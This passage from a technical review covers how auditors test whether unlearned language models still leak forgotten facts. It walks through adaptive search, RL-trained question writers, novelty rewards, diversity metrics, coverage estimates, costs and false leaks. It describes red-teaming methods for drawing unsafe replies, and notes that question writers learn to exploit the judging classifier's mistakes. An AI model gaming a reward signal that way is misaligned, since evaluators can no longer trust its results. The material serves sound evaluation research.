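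RMU had the highest rate of the four here, although it had been one of the most resistant methods in the REBEL experiment. The scoring may explain much of that change. Gupta and colleagues counted any reply with a judge score above 0.2 as a leak, and a person agreed with the verdict in only seven of the ten cases checked. In one of the three disagreements, an RMU model wrongly described Nikolai Abilov as a writer on computer programming, and the reply scored 0.213. In another, a SimNPO model correctly stated a fact about him, but the reply scored 0.190 and was not counted.

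## Reinforcement learning with a reward for varied questions

REBEL starts from scratch for every fact, and its proposing model doesn't get better at writing questions during an audit. With reinforcement learning, the auditor trains the model that writes the questions. This model writes a question, the unlearned model answers it, and a judge model gives the reply a numerical score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the question writer's weights to make highly rewarded questions more likely.

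In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) used this method to look for harmless knowledge that a model loses by accident when a developer makes it unlearn something else. This is the opposite failure from residual knowledge. An auditor could train a question writer to find leaks in a similar way, but would need a different reward and a separate test.

### Why a question writer repeats itself

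Suppose question A earns an average reward of 9 and question B earns 8. A writer that alternates between them averages 8.5, while one that always asks A averages 9, so training favors asking only A. Even if both questions earned 9, the reward would not favor asking both over asking just one. Early luck also reduces variety, because a question that succeeds early comes up more often and training then reinforces it more often.

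*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the writer produces the same high-reward prompt almost every time. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured a milder version in three training runs that rewarded only success. After 24 updates, prompts written for the same goal were 61% to 63% as far apart in meaning as they had been at the start, although their success rate kept rising. In two of the runs, the prompts first became more varied, so an early check would have missed the loss of variety.

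### Rewards for novelty

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to provoke bad behavior. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to write prompts that draw toxic replies from other models. They gave it extra reward for prompts unlike those it had already written, so repeating a prompt earned less. This produced more varied prompts than earlier methods did, and at least as many that drew toxic replies.

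Making the question-writing model more random helped much less than rewarding it for novelty. It slightly increased the variety of meanings but did not affect the variety of wording. Unlike added randomness, a novelty reward takes into account the questions the model has already generated.

Hong and colleagues also found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from a Llama 2 chat model, which had scored 0% for toxicity in its developer's tests. But some of the published examples are more silly than toxic. In one, the model said that a Chinese cook has no personal life, and the classifier rated this 88% likely to be toxic. A question writer trained to earn reward from a classifier will also find questions that exploit the classifier's mistakes.

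*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a similar novelty reward increased variety but made training collapse under some settings. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), a model trained with such a reward can also earn it by rewording the same few strategies.

Other systems encourage variety by keeping an archive of question types. *Stable-GFlowNet* trains the writer to choose prompts in proportion to their reward, so the writer would ask question A about 53% of the time and question B about 47%. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) uses several rounds of training, each of which encourages the writer to find prompts that earlier rounds missed.

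### How the search for lost knowledge works

Ko and colleagues call an accidental loss of knowledge from unlearning a "knowledge hole". A question reveals one only if the question is valid, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set does not contain the answer.

They began with questions that didn't depend on the unlearned model's replies. A language model picked keywords from the forget set and wrote a harmless question about each, such as what the disease lupus is. Ko and colleagues call these adjacent questions. They combined them with questions based on the retain set and used the mixture as starting points for the question writer, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Its reward had five parts:

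$$\text{reward} = J + \lambda_w N_{\text{words}} + \lambda_m N_{\text{meaning}} + \lambda_e H - \beta D$$

$J$ is the score from the judge, GPT-4o mini, which gives 0 to an invalid question, 10 to a valid question that gets a gibberish reply, and a score in between to other valid questions, with higher scores for worse replies. The validity check stops the writer from earning points by asking nonsense. The reward doesn't use the original model's answers, so the writer could also earn points for questions that neither model answers well.

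$N_{\text{words}}$ rewards new wording by using the negative of Self-BLEU, so repeated phrases lower the reward. BLEU measures how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the other questions as the references, so a high score means that the questions repeat one another's phrases. For example, "Who directs the garden?" and "Who directs the library?" share two of their three word pairs.

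$N_{\text{meaning}}$ rewards questions with new meanings. The writer loses reward if a question is close to earlier ones in embedding space, so the term can penalize a paraphrase even if it shares few words with the original.

$H$ is entropy, which is higher when the writer spreads its probability over many possible questions. $D$ is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which helps keep the questions in natural language.

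Both novelty terms had a weight of 1, while entropy and the drift penalty had weights of only 0.001. If an exact repeat scores −1 on each novelty term and a completely new question scores 0, a repeated question that always gets 10 from the judge would have a reward of 8. A new question would then do better only if its judge score were above 8. Novelty therefore mostly affects the writer's choice among questions that already work.

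It's unclear how much the novelty terms contributed. Ko and colleagues tried 12 variations of the training settings and found little change in the results, but none of the variations removed a novelty term completely.

### Counting distinct questions with the Vendi score

Ko and colleagues measured the variety of the finished question sets with Self-BLEU and the Vendi score. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, designed the latter to estimate how many distinct items a collection effectively contains. It starts with a table $K$ of similarities between every pair of the $n$ items, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

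$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

For two questions with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$.

| Two questions | Similarity | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Partly similar | 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |

The score depends on how the auditor measures similarity between questions. It measures how much the questions differ from each other, not how many of the model's failures they cover, so ten unrelated questions score 10 whether the model has ten failures or ten thousand.

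Ko and colleagues report Vendi scores from 0.33 to 0.43 for their own question sets. The formula can't give a value below 1, so they must have rescaled the scores. If they divided by the number of questions, the 75 questions found for RMU would count as about 32 distinct ones.

These scores are weak evidence that the search produced varied questions. Ko and colleagues removed near-duplicates and then used the Vendi score of the adjacent questions to guide how many of the other questions they kept. The two sets' scores are therefore similar partly because of the filtering.

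### What the search found

The experiment covered four unlearning methods. The forget set was biology text from WMDP for RMU, and 50 harmful question-and-answer samples on subjects such as drugs and weapons for the other three. One of those three, LLMU, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and also trains the model to give irrelevant replies to forget-set prompts.

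Ko and colleagues collected every question that earned the top judge score during training. They then used GPT-4o mini to remove invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer, before filtering the rest for variety.

| Method | Top-scoring questions | After validity and overlap checks | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1,627 | 359 | 75 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 1,938 | 1,678 | 350 |
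| NPO + retain | 1,334 | 1,119 | 300 |
| LLMU | 1,837 | 1,640 | 350 |

The checks removed 78% of the questions for RMU but only 11% to 16% for the others. Ko and colleagues think this is because RMU's forget set comes from medical research papers, which contain a lot of harmless information. Most of the failures found for RMU may therefore have involved material the developer had intended the model to forget.

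Some of the remaining 75 questions could have the same problem. Ko and colleagues used a sample of 200 texts as the forget set, but tested a model that the WMDP researchers had already unlearned. If those researchers had used more of the collection for unlearning, a question could pass the check even though its answer was in the real forget set. The remaining questions are all close to the subject, on topics such as vaccines and how cholera bacteria survive in the environment. For the other three methods, the search also found failures on cooking, folklore and entertainment.

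The next table shows how many replies received the lowest quality score, 1 out of 10. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench grades free-text replies out of 10.

| Method | Adjacent questions | Questions found by the search | MMLU before and after | MT-Bench before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 0.585, 0.574 | 7.26, 6.96 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 0.535, 0.516 | 6.70, 5.49 |
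| NPO + retain | 31.7% | 82.3% | 0.535, 0.536 | 6.70, 6.04 |
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 0.535, 0.512 | 6.70, 5.08 |

The original models gave the lowest-scoring kind of reply to at most 1% of the same questions. Ko and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks miss serious damage. That is fair for RMU, but the MT-Bench score fell by almost a quarter for LLMU, so a standard free-text benchmark detected some of the damage in that case.

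Many of the failures also look more like problems with generating text than lost knowledge. When asked how fat affects the flavor of food, the NPO model began a sensible answer about enhancing flavor and then repeated the number 1. The model may still have contained the rest of the answer. MMLU scores barely changed, possibly because the test doesn't require the model to write anything. An auditor could check whether the knowledge was gone by asking the failed questions again in multiple-choice form.

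### Why 98.7% is not a failure rate

The 98.7% for RMU means that 74 of the 75 questions got the lowest score. But Ko and colleagues kept only questions that had drawn terrible replies during the search, so the figure mainly shows that the failures were repeatable. A model that fails on one harmless question in a thousand could produce the same result as a model that fails on half of them, if the search runs until it finds 75 failures.

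*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) makes the same argument about any test set built from a model's mistakes, and calls absolute scores on such sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a success rate is meaningful only if the tester has specified which population of prompts it describes, but adds that red-teaming can still be useful as an "existence proof". The 74 failures prove that the model had problems its MMLU score didn't reveal.

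Ko and colleagues' own measurements at different stages of LLMU training show how little the search results reveal about the amount of damage.

| Training step | Average quality, adjacent questions | Average quality, questions found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| 600 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| 740 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

At step 400, the model still answered the adjacent questions almost as well as the original model, which averaged 7.3. Even so, the search found questions that the step-400 model answered very badly. By step 740, the model was much worse on the adjacent questions, but the search results had hardly changed.

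The 45.7% failure rate on adjacent questions is a better guide to RMU's side effects, because nobody chose those questions for their bad replies. The rate comes from 48 failures out of 105, so chance alone could move it by about ten percentage points either way. It also covers only harmless questions close to the forget set, and the model would probably fail less often on users' ordinary questions.

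*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study of models that accept both images and text, supports the finding that unlearning can damage nearby harmless knowledge. The researchers took general patterns from replies in the forget set, such as giving step-by-step solutions, and wrote questions that applied them to harmless topics. On this fixed set of questions, RMU lowered the average quality of replies by more than 79%, while scores on standard benchmarks fell only modestly.

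GPT-4o mini graded replies both during the search and in the final test, which could have inflated Ko and colleagues' figures. To check this, they repeated the LLMU experiment with three judge models, but updated all the model's weights instead of a small added set. The judges gave the lowest score to between 58% and 61% of the questions found by the search. Because the judges agreed closely, the choice of judge probably matters little, but the rate was far below the main experiment's 89.4%.

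### Repairs that led to new failures

Ko and colleagues then tried to repair the LLMU model, first by training it further on the harmless questions it had failed. One version used ordinary training and the other KL regularization. Both improved the answers to those questions, but the share of forget-set prompts that drew harmful replies rose from zero to 10% with ordinary training and 90% with KL regularization. Since the training questions were supposed to be harmless, LLMU had probably suppressed much of the forbidden material without removing it.

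They also tried adding the failures to the retain set and unlearning again. The original retain set had 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The new set had 600 questions from the search, 100 adjacent questions and 117 from TruthfulQA. After each round of unlearning, they ran a new search and put 600 of its questions into the next retain set.

| Model | Lowest score, new search | Lowest score, adjacent questions |
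|---|---|---|
| First unlearned model | 89.4% | 38.5% |
| After repair round 1 | 87.1% | 8.1% |
| After repair round 2 | 94.9% | 65.2% |
| After repair round 3 | 91.7% | 27.6% |

Every new search found more failures. These percentages have the same limitation as the 98.7%, so they can't show whether the model had fewer failures than before. The adjacent questions are more informative, even though the repaired models had trained on 100 of them. The failure rate on these questions fell sharply in the first round, then rose well above its starting point in the second.

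The repair only partly worked, even on the questions used for it. After the first round, 62% of the 600 questions from the search still scored below 2, compared with about 90% before. Each repair also removed 700 TruthfulQA questions from the retain set, which may have caused some of the new failures. A fairer test would add the failed questions without removing others.

### Adapting the method to find leaks

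The reward that Ko and colleagues used would be unsuitable for finding residual knowledge, because it is highest when the reply is gibberish. A search for leaks would need to compare each reply with the forgotten answer, as the judge from Rybak and colleagues does. The novelty terms would also need to change, because a writer could earn them by finding 20 ways to ask where Nikolai Abilov was born. It would make more sense to reward the first leak of each fact.

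Leaks may also be too rare for the writer to learn from. If one reply in a thousand leaks, 5,000 questions would produce only about five rewards. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a possible solution for rare behaviors. The method uses prompts from a separate model to calculate a lower bound on how likely the behavior is. This gives the writer a smoother reward.

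TOFU would be well suited to testing such a method, because it has a known list of facts and a reference model. An auditor could give a trained question writer and an untrained one the same number of queries, then compare how many different facts each recovered from the unlearned model and from the reference model.

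## Coverage and cost compared

The automated methods differ in what they need before they can start and vary widely in how many prompts they send. The table compares six of these methods. The 11 fixed prompts come from the test of Cascade, and the trained question writer is the one Ko and colleagues used to look for lost knowledge.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What counts as covered | Adapts to replies? | Queries |
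|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 fixed prompts | Each question and its answer | A forget-set question, asked in five ways | No | 11 per fact |
| LUCID | Forget set and retain set | A fact triple found in the deleted text | No | About 4.1 per fact |
| Unlearning Mirage | Original model and a person's name | A fact triple the original model stated | No | 228 to 1,942 calls to build one person's graph |
| LURK | The model's weights | A prompt that draws out a forgotten name or term | Yes | Up to 200 rounds per prompt |
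| REBEL | Each question and its answer, plus output probabilities for multiple choice | A fact that leaks at least once | Yes | Up to 4,220 per fact |
| Trained question writer | Forget set, retain set and original model | A harmless question that gets a very poor reply | Yes, during training | No fixed number per fact |

Most of these methods suit a developer, or an auditor with the developer's help. An outsider would find the Mirage audit easiest, but only while the original model is still available.

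The last column mixes different kinds of work. Building a Mirage graph takes many calls, but they all happen before the unlearned model receives any questions. Shah and colleagues then asked it a sample of 100 questions of each type. An auditor who can ask the unlearned model only a limited number of questions might therefore prefer this method.

### Facts, wordings and failures

An audit can cover facts, wordings or failures. Coverage of facts is the share of the forget set that the questions ask about. Coverage of wordings is the share of question types on a chosen list, such as direct, inverse and multi-step questions, that the audit uses. Coverage of failures is the share of the model's actual leaks that the audit finds. This share can't be calculated directly because the total number of leaks is unknown.

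Suppose a model has forgotten 390 of 400 facts and will reveal the other ten only when asked inverse questions. The table shows what four audits would find if they drew their questions from a list of six types.

| Audit | Facts covered | Question types covered | Leaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question for each fact | 100% | 1 of 6 | 0 of 10 |
| All six types for 40 random facts | 10% | 6 of 6 | About 1 of 10 |
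| 100 very different questions about 5 random facts | 1.25% | 6 of 6 | Probably 0 of 10 |
| One inverse question for each fact | 100% | 1 of 6 | 10 of 10 |

The last audit finds everything with a single question type, but only because the auditor happened to choose the right one. The third audit would score well on measures of variety such as Self-BLEU and the Vendi score but still miss almost all of the facts.

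The MUSE news questions are a real example of the same problem. Even with the highest possible Vendi score, 100 questions that each test one fact would cover only 0.59% of the 16,912 facts that Jiang and colleagues kept for their audit.

Reporting several numbers therefore makes sense. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for security testing under a fixed query budget. It separately measures how quickly the search finds distinct failures, how many of six threat categories they fall into, and how far the prompts are from known ones. Experts also check a sample for false alarms.

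### Counting the filled cells of an archive

An auditor can use a quality-diversity archive to measure coverage of wordings and topics at the same time. The archive is a grid with one cell for each combination of chosen features, and each cell holds the best prompt found so far with those features. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) used such a grid to find prompts that draw unsafe replies from chatbots. The features included risk category and prompt style.

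The search picks a prompt from the archive and a cell to aim for, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. The target model then answers the new prompt. In the basic algorithm, which *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes, the new prompt is stored in the cell if the cell is empty or if the new prompt scores higher than the one already there. A strong prompt therefore can't displace weaker prompts of other kinds, as it could in REBEL.

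For TOFU's largest forget set, an auditor could use a grid with the 20 authors as rows and six question types as columns, which gives 120 cells. If the search finds a leaking prompt for 30 of them, the archive coverage is 25%. Only cells with a leak should count, because an archive can also hold prompts that failed. The pattern of leaks can be as useful as the total. Leaks for every author on inverse questions would suggest a general weakness, while leaks on every question type for one author would suggest that the model had retained a lot of information about that author.

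The percentage depends heavily on how the auditor divides the grid. If the auditor merged the six question types into two groups of three, there would be 40 cells, and the same 30 prompts could fill between 10 and 30 of them. Coverage would then be between 25% and 75% for the same model.

A coarse grid also hides individual facts. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, but the cell for direct questions about Nikolai Abilov counts as filled after one leak, whether of his birthplace or his father's profession. A grid with a row for every fact would solve this but have 2,400 cells to search.

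### Estimating what remains unseen

Archive coverage can't show whether more testing would find more leaks. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, addresses that question. In the classic example, the method estimates the probability that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a species the naturalist hasn't seen before. In an audit, leaked facts take the place of species.

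Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 random probes, and 12 facts leak exactly once each. Other facts may have leaked several times, and most probes may have exposed nothing. Now imagine setting aside one probe at a time and asking whether it exposed a fact that the other 999 missed. That is true of exactly 12 probes. If $f_1$ is the number of facts exposed once and $n$ is the number of probes, the estimate is

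$$P(\text{next probe exposes a new fact}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{1000} = 1.2\%$$

The estimate is rough because the count is small: chance alone could easily have produced 7 or 20 instead of 12. It also assumes that each reply reveals at most one fact. If a reply can reveal several, the formula instead estimates the number of new facts per probe.

The 1.2% is a chance and says little about how many facts remain. It could come from one fact that 1.2% of probes would expose, or from thousands that are each very hard to reach. A related formula, called Chao1, gives a rough minimum by also using $f_2$, the number of facts exposed exactly twice. If $f_2$ is 4, the estimate is about

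$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{12^2}{2 \times 4} = 18 \text{ unseen facts}$$

Software testers use these formulas in fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each route an input can take through a program as a species. In one example, 12 hours of fuzzing an image-processing library had produced 63.6 million inputs, and 447 routes had appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new route was therefore about 7 in a million. After a day it had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. A tester can use this estimate to judge whether continuing is worthwhile.

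Böhme stresses that such an estimate applies only to inputs the generator can produce, and the same is true of questions. If a generator never produces inverse questions, the estimate could fall almost to zero while the model still answers all of them.

### Good-Turing and language models

Researchers have recently applied the idea to language models, though mostly for other purposes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it to analyze facts that appear only once in the training data. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what an auditor would need by estimating how much of a model's knowledge hasn't yet appeared in its output.

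Researchers asked nine models to list mathematical theorems, requesting 20 at a time in 30,000 separate queries. They checked the replies against outside sources, merged different names for the same theorem and counted how often each one appeared. They then used a smoothed version of Good-Turing to predict how many more would appear with further queries. GPT-4o named 702 theorems, and they estimated that it knew 1,189.

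These totals need caution because they are predictions for 100 times as many queries, and Böhme cites advice to predict no further than twice the existing sample. Some of the results also contradict each other. The estimate for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was 1,723 diseases that affect particular parts of the body, but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds.

Merging duplicates matters just as much in an audit. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that counting paraphrases as separate items inflates the number of items seen once, which makes the estimate too high. If one reply gives Abilov's birthplace as "Astana" and another as "the capital of Kazakhstan", the auditor should count one fact that leaked twice.

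### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

The thought experiment with 1,000 probes works only if every probe comes from the same source in the same way, so that the next one resembles those already sent. In an adaptive search, earlier replies change the later probes. The search may keep returning to a promising fact, so few facts leak exactly once and the estimate is low. It may then find a new kind of question that exposes many other facts.

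Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied this problem in fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs. The chance of finding a particular error rises as such a fuzzer learns, so the standard estimates are much too low. A tester who relies on them might need to run the program orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. In a small example from Böhme's earlier work, the formula predicted after ten minutes of fuzzing that tests would reach 71.7% of the code after 15 minutes, but they reached 83.3% because the fuzzer had adapted.

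REBEL would cause a different problem because it stops at a fact's first leak, so each fact it exposes leaks exactly once. The number of facts seen once would then equal the number of successes, and the formula would give a meaningless result.

Even with random probes, the estimate can be wrong if some discoveries always occur together. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) reports that Good-Turing can overestimate the remaining risk in software because it treats parts of a program as independent, when one part may run only if another does. Facts could be linked similarly if a model that reveals an author's name usually goes on to give the author's birthplace.

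Checking the estimate after every probe is also a problem, because an auditor who stops the first time it seems low enough will often have stopped on a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound that remains valid whenever testing stops.

Their method imagines a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level $u$, such as 5%. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by

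$$1 + \lambda(u - Z)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet and $Z$ is 1 if the test revealed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise. The gambler gains a little from each uneventful test and loses much more when something new appears. If the true chance were still above 5%, the money would be unlikely ever to grow twentyfold. A twentyfold gain is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below 5%. The full method combines bets of different sizes that start at different times.

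Li, Hays and colleagues tested this on records of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 types. The bound held throughout in 97.3% of trials, against a target of 95%, and was tighter than two bounds based on Good-Turing.

The method allows some adaptation if the tester knows how much more or less often each task appears in testing than in real use. An auditor could meet that condition by deciding to ask twice as many questions about one author. Meeting it with REBEL would be very hard, because nobody knows how often ordinary users would write each of its prompts.

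### Calls, prices and human time

An audit often takes more model calls than it has questions, because other models write the questions and judge the replies. LUCID needs one call to write questions for each of its 16,912 news facts. The unlearned model then answers 69,609 questions, and grading the replies with a judge model would take another 69,609 calls, for a total of about 156,000. Jiang and colleagues avoided the judge calls by using ROUGE and an entailment model.

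A Mirage graph needs at least three calls for each entity: one to ask about it, one to extract facts from the answer and one to look for aliases. With an average of 140.5 entities, that would be about 420 calls. The upper figure of 1,942 is more than four times as high because of additional alias checks and repeated failed calls. The developer makes these calls only once for each person and original model. Spread over the 12 unlearning methods that Shah and colleagues tested, 1,942 calls is about 160 per method.

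REBEL allows up to 4,220 prompts per fact, or 1.69 million for 400 facts. Each prompt also needs one call to write it and another to judge the reply, so the total could reach 5.06 million calls. Only the facts that never leak use all 4,220 prompts. The success rates that Rybak and colleagues report imply that those facts took 675,200 prompts for SimNPO and about 1.55 million for GradDiff.

API prices vary widely between models, so the costs in the next table are based on a round, flat price of $0.50 per million tokens rather than any provider's price list. At an assumed 400 tokens per call, one dollar buys 5,000 calls.

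| Audit | Calls | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage graph for one person | 228 to 1,942 | $0.05 to $0.39 |
| LUCID on the news collection, one unlearned model | About 156,000 | $31 |
| REBEL on 400 TOFU facts, one unlearned model | Up to 5.06 million | Up to $1,013 |

All three are cheap compared with writing questions by hand. Shah and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for WMDP's 4,157 questions, or at least $48 each. But writing WMDP required experts in dangerous subjects, so handwritten questions about novels or invented authors would cost less.

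Filtering out questions that the original model fails can save money when an auditor has several unlearned models to test. For the news collection, the original model first answers all 69,609 questions, and an entailment model found the right answer in only 23,605 of its replies. Each unlearned model then needs to answer only those 23,605 questions. Testing four unlearned models this way takes about 164,000 questions in total, instead of 278,000. With just one model to test, filtering would increase the number of questions but still make the results easier to interpret.

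Human review is likely to cost more than any of this. LUCID reported 21,650 leaks by the entailment measure after unlearning by gradient ascent with KL regularization. Reading them all at one minute each would take about 360 hours. Reading a random sample of 400 would take less than seven hours and would be enough to estimate the false alarm rate to within about five percentage points.

Auditors can also trade human time for computing. In one version of the method from Li, Hays and colleagues, a cheap model labels every result and the tester checks a random portion. To show that the chance of a new failure was below 10%, this version needed 896 checked labels on average instead of 3,045. However, it had to run 8,943 test sessions, compared with 3,045 when every label was checked. That is a good exchange if a session costs pennies and an expert's time doesn't. (In the experiment, a strong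 language model stood in for the human checkers.)

### Broad questions first, then a search

Given these costs, it makes sense to audit in stages, starting with cheap questions about every fact and saving the expensive search for a sample of those that haven't leaked. The repeated-sampling results from Rybak and colleagues show how quickly the returns diminish. The next table uses their SimNPO model and 400 TOFU facts, assuming the auditor drops each fact after the stage in which it leaks.

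| Replies sampled per fact | Facts tested | Extra prompts | New leaks | Prompts per new leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 74 | 54 |
| Next 90 | 326 | 29,340 | 64 | 458 |
| Next 900 | 262 | 235,800 | 43 | 5,484 |

The last stage takes about 100 times as many prompts per leak as the first. After the second stage, 138 of the 400 facts have leaked. An auditor could reasonably stop there and run REBEL on only 50 of the remaining 262, chosen at random. The whole audit would take at most 244,340 prompts, about a seventh of the maximum for running REBEL on all 400 facts.

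REBEL exposed 240 of the 400 facts in the full experiment. If these included the 138 that had already leaked, the other 102 came from the remaining 262. A sample of 50 from those 262 would then contain about 20 leaks. An auditor who saw 20 leaks in the sample would estimate that 61% of all 400 facts could leak, with a likely range of 53% to 70%, which is close to the 60% that the full search found.

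The first stage would probably be more useful with several types of question than with one question repeated. Dahal and colleagues used inverse questions to show that paraphrases alone can miss a lot, and adding a few elimination or multi-step questions would cost little.

The sample has to be random for the estimate to work. An auditor who searches only the most promising survivors may find more leaks but can't use them to estimate the leak rate among the rest. A sample also leaves most survivors unsearched, which may be acceptable when a developer is comparing unlearning methods. But if one of the facts is somebody's home address, the auditor should run the full search on it.

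All of these plans assume that the auditor knows what the model was supposed to forget. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* describes Targeted Active Search, a method for when the forget set is unknown and the number of queries is limited. It first queries broadly, then concentrates on the subjects where the model's replies look most unusual. On TOFU it used up to 5,000 queries, whereas trying every combination of name and question wording would take 804,138.

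Much of that saving comes from merging questions that mean the same thing. TOFU has 3,606 distinct wordings, which the researchers reduced to 74 and then to 30 short factual questions. Pairing those 30 questions with 223 names gives only 6,690 combinations, and 5,000 queries is about three-quarters of that. The adaptive search still helps, since it always identified the forgotten author in two of the three models even without merging the wordings.

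## When a recovered answer does not prove retained knowledge

The more prompts an auditor tries, the more likely the audit is to record a false leak, in which an answer counts as recovered although the model has not retained the fact. The prompt may contain the answer or narrow it down, the model may guess correctly or infer the answer from facts that were not meant to be removed, or the judge may mark a wrong answer as correct. REBEL can send thousands of prompts about one fact and needs only one success, so even rare false leaks matter.

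### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question and picks an option at random each time. The chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%$$

A real model's repeated guesses are correlated, because a model that leans toward option B will mostly choose B again. A model that always chooses B gets about a quarter of the questions right, however often the auditor asks. When Rybak and colleagues asked each of six unlearned models 100 WMDP questions, ten times per question, the share of questions with at least one right answer ranged from 22% to 50%. After 1,000 attempts per question, the range was still only 24% to 66%.

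Rewording can break that habit. If each new wording pushes the model toward a different letter, the attempts become more like independent guesses, and the best-of-many score climbs toward 100% even if the model has retained no knowledge. REBEL's highest score on WMDP, 93%, is about what ten independent guesses would achieve. The model may not have been guessing, but the paper doesn't measure the score that guessing alone would produce, which could be anywhere from 25% to nearly 100%. A simple test would be to label one of the wrong options as the hidden answer and run the search again. If REBEL could steer the model to the wrong option just as often, its success with the right one would be weak evidence of retained knowledge.

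Open questions have more possible answers, but some are still easy to guess. In one MUSE news article, a bus route to the Polish town of Hel changes its number from 666. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 replies from a reference model that hadn't trained on the article, and one gave the correct new number, 669, which is a natural guess because it is close to the old one. A full name is harder to guess. In 128 attempts to name an invented author from Tel Aviv, the reference model came no closer than "Amos Golan". An NPO model gave the right name, Moshe Ben-David, which is much better evidence of residual knowledge.

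### Eliciting text the model never learned

A powerful enough search can produce an answer that has nothing to do with what the model learned. Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025) showed this with soft tokens in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. A language model converts each token in a prompt into a list of numbers. A soft token is a list that an auditor with access to the model's internals chooses directly, and it doesn't have to match any real word.

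The auditor adds soft tokens to an ordinary question and uses the model's gradients to adjust them until the model produces a chosen text, such as a forgotten TOFU answer. If 3,000 rounds of adjustment aren't enough, the auditor doubles the number of soft tokens, up to 16. In theory, a model that has forgotten the text should need more soft tokens than a model that remembers it.

Chen and colleagues tried this with seven unlearning methods on two Llama models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The table shows the average number of soft tokens needed for each TOFU answer.

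| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned, seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. It was as easy to get the answers from a model that had never seen the invented authors as from one that had trained on them. (Llama 2 came out before TOFU, so this comparison is cleaner than the one for Llama 3, which came out afterwards.)

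Chen and colleagues then removed the question and tried to elicit random strings of letters, digits and symbols, which almost certainly do not appear in any training data. One soft token was enough to elicit 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. Some runs failed and needed new starting values, but the search succeeded for all five 150-character strings.

This is less surprising given that a soft token in these models has 4,096 adjustable numbers, while 150 random characters from a set of 94 contain only about 980 bits of information. The search can in effect write the target text into the prompt in a form that people can't read. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against using such results to declare an unlearning method ineffective.

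A black-box auditor can't use soft tokens, and ordinary text gives a search much less control. Chen and colleagues leave open whether text prompts could force a model to produce a whole forgotten passage. Text searches still need a comparison with a model that never learned the answer. If a search guided by the answer can also recover it from that model, recovering it from the unlearned model doesn't prove that the unlearned model remembers it.

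### What a text prompt can carry

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined how much information a text prompt could add. Earlier researchers had optimized a 100-token prefix that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on about 1,300 WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the prefix can hold up to

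$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Specifying the right option for 55% of the questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prefix could in principle contain every answer it seemed to recover. That is unlikely, because the earlier researchers optimized the prefix on fewer than ten questions, and there is no obvious way the other answers could have ended up in it.

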